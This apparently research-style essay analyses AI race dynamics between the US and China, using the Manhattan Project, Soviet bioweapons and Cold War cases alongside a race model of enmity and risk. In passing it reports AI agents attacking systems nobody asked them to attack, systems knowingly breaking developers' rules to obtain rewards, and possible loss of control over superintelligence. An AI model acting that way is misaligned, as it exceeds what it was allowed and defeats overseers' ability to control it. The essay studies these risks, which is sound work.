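The project continued after the fear of a Nazi bomb proved unfounded, which suggests that it did not depend on that fear. British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), but the Americans did not accept what little the British told them. An Allied intelligence mission convinced General Leslie Groves, the project's director, of this in late 1944. Stan Norris writes in a comment on Wellerstein's *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012) that Groves tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The project tested its first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

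Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, sailed for home on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a later memoir, he explains that the work lost its purpose once it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project. His departure may not have been wholly voluntary. Wellerstein reports a biographer's argument that Rotblat's British superior also had a diplomatic reason to remove anyone who was not a British citizen.

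Rotblat later considered why other scientists had stayed on the Manhattan Project. They most often cited scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

None of these reasons involves a rival getting the bomb first. Japan was an enemy, but its nuclear program had only about 100 researchers, and the Americans wanted the bomb to use against Japan, not to keep Japan from getting one first. They were comparing an American bomb with no bomb at all, and that comparison depends on how much they valued having the bomb, not on e.

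Rivalry with the Soviet Union may have mattered more to the project's leaders. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Wellerstein finds this account plausible but a little "too perfect". According to CERN Courier, British prime minister Winston Churchill and James Byrnes, who became US secretary of state in 1945, wanted the political advantage of being the only side with atomic bombs. The Soviet program had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, so the United States was in little danger of losing a race to it. A desire for supremacy therefore explains the continued effort better than a fear of defeat.

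Fear of Germany seems to have been necessary to start the project but not to finish it, and money also helps explain why. Ord reports that the United States spent about $15 million on the project in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the last three. One method of enriching uranium took 27% of the budget, and 89% of that went into building the plant. Once such plants existed, finishing a bomb cost far less than starting from nothing, so a government that would never have begun the project to defeat Japan could still have good reason to complete it for that purpose.

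By 1945 the leading physicists no longer took ignition seriously, so this does not show that the leaders would have accepted a risk of extinction without an enemy to beat. They did accept the shared danger of a nuclear arms race. The physicist Niels Bohr foresaw the race and proposed making the Soviets partners in controlling the bomb. President Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill distrusted the Soviets and blocked the plan.

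Albert Einstein signed a letter in 1939 urging Roosevelt to act, but in 1947 he told Newsweek that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing". He regretted misjudging Germany's progress, and did not say that a Nazi bomb would have been less terrible. Ord considers the race reasonable given what people knew. Germany had shown an early interest in the bomb and spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But signs of the American work sped up the German program slightly, so racing probably made a German bomb a little more likely.

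### Biological weapons and the Sverdlovsk leak

The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons in secret after signing a 1972 treaty that banned them. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Emery-Xu and colleagues date the leak to 1982 and put the deaths at more than 100. They also report that Soviet biologists said they put performance before safety partly because the United States might catch up. But the United States had ended its own biological weapons program in 1969, so the Soviets were racing a rival that had dropped out, much as the Americans had been in 1944.

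The anthrax case is a weak example of a shared catastrophe. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the victims were Soviet citizens and the United States was never in danger. The case is better evidence that a weapon can cause a disaster before anyone has won the race, a possibility the original race model rules out. Stafford and colleagues note that pathogens escaped from Soviet weapons laboratories several times, and a more contagious one could have spread abroad.

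Emery-Xu and colleagues also mention an argument that countries have seldom used biological weapons because they are likely to infect the user. If so, the shared danger discouraged their use but did not stop the Soviet Union from developing them.

### Better dead than red

During the Cold War, some anti-communists in the West said they would be "better dead than red". Taken literally and applied to nuclear war, the slogan implies that e is above 1. If victory is worth 1, catastrophe 0 and a Soviet victory −0.2, then e is 1.2, and even certain destruction is better than certain defeat. Compton took the opposite view, preferring Nazi slavery to the end of mankind.

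People who repeated the slogan may have meant only that they would give up their own lives for freedom, as soldiers do, and not that everyone else should die too. The slogan could also serve as a threat, since an enemy is less likely to attack a country that seems willing to die rather than surrender. The slogan is therefore poor evidence of what anyone would have done in a crisis.

President Eisenhower's decisions are more informative. Stafford and colleagues describe how he authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion if they could not reach him. Eisenhower knew that this increased the risk of an accidental nuclear war if someone did "something foolish down the chain of command". Because he kept the decision secret, it could not have deterred the Soviets, and its purpose was apparently to improve the chances of winning a war. Eisenhower thus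 accepted some extra risk of a shared catastrophe to avoid defeat, which requires e to be above zero but does not require it to be close to 1.

### What carries over to AI

AI differs from the bomb in ways that make these cases an uncertain guide. Ord notes that the world is not on the brink of total war, that AI is not primarily a weapon, and that companies may play a larger part than governments. The danger is also harder to assess. Konopinski could make pessimistic assumptions about nitrogen and still show that the reaction would die out, but nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Its safety also depends on how carefully people build it, so a race can do more to make it dangerous.

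Senator Cruz judged a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe worth taking to beat China, which is at least 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. Even if Buck's number is too low by a factor of a thousand, the risk Cruz accepted is still at least 30 times larger. Part of the gap may exist because people accept a risk more easily when they doubt it is real.

The mistake about Germany is the part of this history that could most easily happen again. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that a US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, but judges that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, an American crash program would again be competing with a rival that had not entered the race. The Manhattan Project also suggests that such a program might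 not stop when its leaders learned that the rival was not racing.

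## The belief that the first to build AGI takes everything

The scientists who feared a German bomb had a particular enemy in mind. But a state or company can also fear losing to a rival it has nothing against, if it believes that whoever builds AGI first will have lasting power over everyone else. A country that came second would then depend on the winner's goodwill, and even an ally might withdraw that goodwill after its next election.

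The belief increases enmity (e) by making a rival's victory seem worse. Suppose a state puts e at 0.5 if its rival would gain lasting dominance, but at only 0.02 if the rival would merely finish first. If the state is certain the rival would gain dominance, it will accept a 50% risk of catastrophe to prevent the rival's safe victory. If it thinks dominance only 10% likely, but feels the same about the rival and values winning and catastrophe as before, e is the weighted average of the two figures, or about 0.07.

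### From the intelligence explosion to "whoever wins AI, wins"

The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the basic idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". He wrote about this machine as humanity's last invention and did not address which country would make it.

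In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the original race model, argued that if the intelligence explosion took only days or weeks, a project slightly ahead of its rivals might complete it before they began. Bostrom called the result a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination".

Politicians and executives have since adopted the conclusion, usually without the argument for it. In 2017, Russian president Vladimir Putin told students that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world", but added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. In 2025, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2026 essay in which Mark Zuckerberg,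 the head of Meta, supported measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Some of these statements claim only that a lead is valuable. Amodei went further in September 2026, writing that even if projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party avoided losing control of their AI, they would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei never explains how a better model becomes military domination. A complete argument would need five claims:

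- AI speeds up research on AI.
- This makes a small lead grow.
- A large lead in AI brings military or economic dominance.
- Rivals cannot copy, steal or counter the leader's advantage in time.
- The leader keeps control of its AI.

Someone can find each claim plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. If each of the first four claims is 80% likely given the ones before it, there is only a 41% chance that all four are true, and e in the example above is 0.22. If each is 50% likely, the chance falls to 6% and e to 0.05.

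### AI that speeds up AI research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

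The estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

Anthropic similarly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold in its public risk report in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in a confidential version that the true figure might be above two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

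Whether a doubling in research speed leads to an explosion depends on how much research each further doubling requires. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research in a year. If the next doubling requires the same amount of research, it will take six months, the one after that will take three, and the pace will in theory become unlimited within two years. If each doubling requires twice as much research as the last, doublings will keep coming once a year. If each requires more than twice as much, they will come further apart each time.

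METR has so far seen no strong diminishing returns or obvious bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that bottlenecks could still appear. One possible bottleneck is research work other than coding. A reader discussing an analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa pointed out that if half the work isn't coding, and nothing can replace it, even infinitely fast coding can only double the output.

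The evidence is therefore good that AI speeds up AI research. Whether the gains will keep building on each other is still unknown.

### Whether a small lead grows

Faster research enlarges a lead only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals do. If a company is six months ahead and both it and its rival start working twice as fast, the rival needs only three months to reach the leader's current position. If only the leader doubles its speed, after six months the rival is a year behind.

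So far, no company has pulled far ahead of the others. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") (祁, 2026) reports scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 and the best models from OpenAI and Google both score 62. These scores cover only released models, so a company whose AI helps build its next model might be further ahead than they show.

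Reports on the gap between American and Chinese models conflict much more. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays estimates by Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a later figure:

| Source | Period | Chinese models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Abiri | Thirteen months, reported in 2025 | 9%, falling to 2% |
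| ChinaTechNews | Year before June 2026 | 10% to 15% on average |
| ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |
| 祁 | December 2026 | 28% (47 points against 65) |

China probably did not fall that far behind in two months. In late October, Artificial Analysis made its tests harder by adding realistic software engineering, scientific research and more questions that it keeps private. A Chinese Kimi model ranked fourth in the world under the old tests dropped sharply under the new ones, and the best Chinese model is now 12th. 祁 thinks the new tests are better because they measure whether a model can do long and difficult work. If so, the earlier figures made the gap look too small.

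Ahmed says the gap could widen because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. 祁 suspects that self-improvement is also helping the American companies. That would be an early sign of a lead that reinforces itself, but the new tests and the crackdown came at about the same time, so nobody can yet tell how much self-improvement contributes.

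### From better AI to dominance

It is also unclear how large a lead would bring dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, describe AI progress as a series of numbered levels. People who believe the winner takes everything assume that at some level, a country's AI will let it dominate even a rival one level behind. But a country at level 30 might dominate only rivals still at level 15, so a lead of a few months may be far too small.

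The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any lead would be enough to conquer a nuclear power. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion, and the United States, despite its advantages, has been unable to make it give them up. By the same reasoning, even an enormous economic boom from AGI would not enable the United States or China to conquer the other.

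To escape this, the leader would need to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or intercept nearly all of them. For a first strike to succeed, the leader would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, airborne bomber and hidden stockpile. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, with no realistic way to rehearse them, while the rival added decoys.

A perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough either, because a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory, the way smugglers bring in drugs. If AI made the oceans transparent, a country could move its missile submarines to a lake. It could also disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

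Fearon adds that some limits apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses where to attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out. A brilliant weapon design still needs factories, trained soldiers and thousands of decisions by people who disagree.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broader case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to use those products well. The last step depends on how fast organizations, habits and laws change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work. If AI follows this pattern, the first country to build AGI will initially gain little from it,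 and its rivals will have years to respond.

Supporters of the belief can reply that superintelligence might find ways of disarming a nuclear power that nobody has imagined. Rendall and colleagues point out that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Nobody could have conceived of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. People who speculate about what superintelligence could do to a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

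This shows only that we cannot rule dominance out, not that it is likely. Fearon also notes that if superintelligence could do anything physically possible, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

A better reply to both arguments is that AI may remove the delays they rely on. AI could design the factories, run the robots and do much of the organizing. Rendall and colleagues cite an estimate that, if nobody agrees to slow down, a century of technological progress is likely to happen in a decade. Software also needs no factories, so an advantage in hacking could matter immediately. Fearon concedes that an AI able to disable an enemy's communications while protecting its own side's could greatly help conventional forces, at least for a while.

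Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Rendall and colleagues cite a finding by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) that AI systems out-persuade human experts. This weakens the prediction, though persuading individuals is far from controlling a country.

Nuclear weapons also protect only the countries that have them or have a reliable ally who does. Most countries would have to worry about a rival with a much smaller lead. Even a nuclear power could become permanently poorer and more dependent on its rival. That prospect would increase e, but by less than the prospect of conquest would.

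### Copying, stealing and striking back

Followers can usually match an achievement with fewer resources than the leader used. *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that returns diminish as companies add data and computing power, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. Followers can also distill the leader's models by training their own on the outputs. Chinese companies came close to the best American models with far less computing power, partly by making training more efficient.

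Leading developers can make copying harder by restricting access and keeping their methods secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If AI begins to discover better training methods and the leader keeps them secret, followers may fall further behind even as older capabilities become cheaper.

Rivals could still steal the models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, of which only the highest would stop a determined operation by a powerful state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching the highest would take more than a few months. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Brundage cites reports that hackers breached OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google. A thief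 would need enough computing power to run and improve a stolen model, and China has far less of it than the United States. AI may also improve defenses against theft.

As a last resort, a rival could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that a threat to do so is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would probably also be too unreliable to justify a war. Rendall and colleagues share some of these doubts but think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it was sure its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

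Copying and theft, the easiest of these responses to carry out, also work best against small leads. One reader of Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, looked into the question and put the chance that a lone superintelligence would bring decisive advantage below 10%. That figure is a judgment, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate it.

### Keeping control of the winning AI

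In 1965, Good had added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. An AI that did not meet this condition might dominate everyone, including the country that built it. *Against racing to AGI* argues that an intelligence explosion would make loss of control more likely, because developers would have less time to test each system before it built the next. A fast intelligence explosion could therefore make a small lead decisive, but it would also make it less likely that any human held the advantage.

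Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey China. The charge is only partly fair, since Amodei wrote that China could dominate *even if* it avoided losing control of its AI.

Current evidence doesn't settle whether developers could control much stronger systems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Rendall and colleagues point to current systems that knowingly break their developers' rules to obtain rewards. Delaney raises the more hopeful possibility that a superintelligence would refuse to help its country subdue others.

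Doubts about control may not make a state less willing to race, because it will also trust its rival less to keep control. If e is 0.22 and the state sees a 20% chance that its rival will lose control, the highest risk it will accept rises from 22% to about 38%. The state then has more reason to want everyone to stop, but also more reason to go first if it is certain that its rival will go ahead.

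### Markets with one or two winners

A company can have high enmity without fearing world domination if it believes that one or two companies will end up with nearly all the customers. Growth could reinforce itself because revenue pays for computing power, which improves models, and better models attract more revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026.

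The same figures show that being early has not secured OpenAI's lead. Its revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, a company with a tenth of its rival's revenue would catch up in a little over two years. Todd also notes fierce competition from open-source models, which keeps prices below what the technology is worth to customers.

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. One of the Chinese companies, DeepSeek, was almost unknown before it wiped $1 trillion off the value of American technology stocks in early 2025.

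The market may still consolidate as the cost of training rises. But so far, a company that falls behind can recover if its money lasts. A company that has borrowed heavily might not survive long enough to recover, so it could have high enmity even in a market where leads are short. None of this gives a government much reason to fear another country's victory, since two companies dominating a market is very different from one country dominating the world.

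### If the belief is false but widely held

Competitors act on the value of e they believe in, so overestimating e makes catastrophe more likely. Suppose that two states both put e at 0.5 because they expect the winner to dominate, when a correct estimate would be 0.07. If they know each other's capabilities and μ is 1, the original race model gives a 42% risk of catastrophe when e is 0.5 and 7% when it is 0.07. Most of the risk would therefore come from the states' belief that losing would be much worse than it really would be.

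A state that sees through this belief can still have reason to race against a rival that holds it. *Against racing to AGI* assigns rough payoffs to two states. If winning brings dominance, racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint 3, so each state races whatever the other does. If a state doubts that winning brings dominance, racing alone is worth only 3 to it, so it gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. But if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back 0, so the doubting state races too.

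These payoffs may overstate the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone but leave the payoff for holding back against a racing rival at 0. If the winner probably cannot dominate, losing should also be less bad, because the loser might catch up later. If that payoff were above 1, a state that did not expect the winner to dominate could hold back even if its rival raced.

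The belief can also create a race where none existed, because a country that hurries in the expectation that others will gives them a reason to hurry too. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving many leading models away. The belief could also lead to war, even if the first to build AGI would not gain a lasting advantage. Bauschard cites a warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought that American companies were close to such an advantage.

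Evidence may be slow to correct the belief, partly because some of the people who spread it benefit from it. Abiri argues that the belief helps companies avoid regulation and gives politicians a simple story. A government can prepare for AGI without deciding whether the belief is true. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whoever leads, partly by developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. If these defenses worked, coming second would be less dangerous, and the United States would have less reason to take risks to come first.

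## The security dilemma between the United States and China

A government that arms itself against a rival may make the rival more dangerous. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), the political scientist John Herz described how states arm because no world government will protect them. Their neighbors cannot be sure the weapons are only for defense, so they arm too. All of them end up less secure, even if none of them wanted to attack. Herz called this the *security dilemma*.

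In most of the race models, enmity (e) is a fixed trait of each competitor. The security dilemma suggests that rivals can raise each other's enmity. Suppose the United States and China both start with an e of 0.3, each knows the other's capability, and μ is 1. The original race model then gives a 27% risk of catastrophe. If e rises to 0.6 on both sides because each takes steps that make its victory look more threatening to the other, the risk rises to 48%, although the technology is the same.

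### Two conditions that make the dilemma worse

Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) why the dilemma is severe at some times and mild at others. It gets worse when attacking is easier than defending, because a state that waits may lose. It also gets worse when defensive steps look offensive. A fortress cannot invade anyone, but a navy strong enough to protect Britain's shipping could also blockade other countries. Together, the two conditions give four cases:

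| | Defensive steps look defensive | Defensive steps look offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Defense has the advantage | Very stable | Suspicion, but every state can still be secure |
| Attack has the advantage | Aggression is tempting, but peaceful states can recognize each other | Very dangerous |

States' beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage can matter as much as the truth. Before the First World War, European governments expected a quick attack to succeed, and their plans for one helped turn a crisis into a war. In the trench warfare that followed, defense turned out to have the advantage.

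Nobody yet knows whether AI favors attack. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that it will, for example by helping people invent biological weapons, and note that AI can both strengthen and undermine computer security. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis. A race to superintelligence could also reward haste, as an advantage for attack does. If the first to build it could dominate everyone else, waiting would be dangerous even for a state with excellent defenses.

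Defensive steps in AI can look offensive. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in an enemy's, and the secrecy that protects a model from thieves also hides its purpose. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is ahead, and both could enter a war expecting to win.

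Some proposals openly combine defense and attack. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recommends a highly secure American program, partly because China might compromise the hardware and software of a less secure one. The program would also include counterintelligence that "disrupts similar projects by adversaries". A Chinese planner who read this would have good reason to prepare for sabotage.

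Even a lead in ordinary AI development can look threatening. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official could give the same reason for wanting China to be ahead, but both countries cannot be ahead at once.

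### When relative gains matter

A state may refuse a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits its rival more. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell argued that this worry about relative gains depends on whether the rival could use its advantage for coercion. The states in Powell's model ultimately care only about their own gains. But if a state could gain more from war than it would lose by fighting, the one that benefits more from a deal can later use its strength to take from the other. When the losses from war would be too great, the difference in gains matters much less and the states can cooperate.

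Suppose a deal to share AI research would be worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, and no deal is worth 0 to either. If China could use its extra 2 to make the United States give up 4 in concessions, the United States would end up with −1 and should refuse the deal. It should accept if nuclear weapons made such coercion impossible, because it would then keep its 3.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* uses a "rivalry coefficient" that reflects an assumption that states care about relative gains. Powell's argument implies that this coefficient should be large only if a lead in AI gives one side power over the other. Current trade policy fits this pattern. The United States has tightened its limits on AI chips, while the two countries have proposed lower tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's non-strategic goods, such as farm products, which give neither side much power to coerce the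 other.

### How American policy counts a Chinese lead

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it never became law. Abiri reports that supporters of the ban warned the country would lose to China without it. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July under the title *Winning the Race*, promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers".

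President Trump took the same position in September 2026, when several AI executives called for slower development. He repeated to reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, and he downplayed the need for a slowdown (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites American reports that Trump also called critics of AI "very negative forces" that day and said that the scenarios they described would not happen. The article also reports, from the same American coverage, that House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted safety measures but said that day that losing the lead to China would be a "national security threat".

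Abiri calls the reasoning behind such policies the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk. Anyone who took this view literally would accept almost any chance of catastrophe to avoid a delay. Trump and Johnson both say they want guardrails, so they do not go that far.

Trump denies the danger, so little can be inferred from his statements about the level of enmity, e. Evidence that the danger is real might change the policy even if attitudes toward China stayed the same. If e is close to 1, such evidence would make much less difference.

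Some of the pressure to race came from companies that stood to benefit. The day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who, in an essay opposing safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison is a reason to check the companies' claims, which may still be true.

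### Amodei's two essays

Amodei treats both a loss of control and a Chinese lead as grave dangers. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, argues for slowing down because AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

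The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks that until China agrees to slow down too, companies in democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. His reasons, which Bauschard quotes, are distrust of the Chinese projects' safety and fear of military domination.

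This rule limits the delay but not the risk. Suppose the American lead is seven months and making the next systems safe would take 12. Without a deal, the companies would have to go ahead after seven months, however dangerous the systems still were. The formula for acceptable risk, 1 − (1 − e)(1 − q), can give a different answer. If e is 0.2 and China has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, the companies should go ahead only if their own risk is below 44%, and otherwise let China win.

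*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argues that the danger of AI depends on how carefully people build it, and so rejects comparing its development to a roll of the dice. It calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. It also outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, restrict how fast AI can improve itself, and pace development more generally. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the limit on self-improvement to itself.

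Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The rule is supposed to keep the slowdown from helping China, but it works only if the companies know how large their lead is. If they think they are nine months ahead but are really four, they could fall behind while following the rule exactly.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might gain from rules that preserved the current ranking. This objection applies better to the voluntary steps than to the proposed law, which Congress would write. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably to the first essay. *Dario Amodei Again Urges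 Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the second met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is too optimistic, the risk remaining after the companies use up their lead could be high, and the lack of a limit on that risk matters more.

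Bauschard asks what China would be leading in, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots and factories. A gap matters if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China could attack American weapons through computer networks and the United States could not detect the attack. This is close to Powell's point about coercion. A general ranking of models cannot show whether a gap has this effect.

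The essays' language may also make the third step harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argues that China will not negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, but acknowledges that the study did not cover political leaders.

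Beijing reacted badly to Amodei's AI slowdown plan. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that Amodei had also asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI.

A deeper problem is that China may reject the plan. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. China's objection would be reasonable if its leaders feared an American victory as much as Amodei fears a Chinese one.

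### How bad a Chinese victory would be

The main argument for high enmity (e) is that the Chinese government would use advanced AI to make its rule permanent and extend its power abroad. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei described China as an autocracy with a "high-tech surveillance state" and the country most likely to overtake the United States. Anthropic argues that the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use AI to entrench authoritarian rule, and that the countries that lead in AI will shape the rules for everyone. Rendall and colleagues consider the fear of lasting totalitarianism reasonable because superintelligence could do so much to coerce and manipulate people.

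Some of this harm does not depend on who wins. The Chinese government can watch its own citizens with AI that is a year behind the best. A Chinese victory adds to the harm mainly if it lets the government control people elsewhere, or if falling behind would have weakened its control at home.

An American victory might also be worse than its supporters assume. Rendall and colleagues warn that a monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator in the United States. In his January essay, Amodei ranks AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments, because the companies control the data centers and can influence millions of users.

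How much these points matter depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with catastrophe. Suppose that an American victory is worth 1 and catastrophe 0. A world in which China leads but other countries stay independent might be worth 0.9, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship 0.1. If a Chinese victory had a 10% chance of leading to the dictatorship, e would be 0.18. If the danger of tyranny at home made an American victory worth only 0.9, e would fall to about 0.09. Justifying a much higher value would require showing that a Chinese victory was likely to lead to worldwide dictatorship.

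### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Chinese leaders present AI as a shared project. At the Washington summit in September, President Xi Jinping said that AI must remain "always under human control" and serve people's well-being. In July, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Jia Guide, promoted a Chinese initiative on global AI governance and spoke of sharing AI's benefits, according to the state news agency Xinhua. Such statements are weak evidence that China is not racing, because a government secretly doing so would probably make them too.

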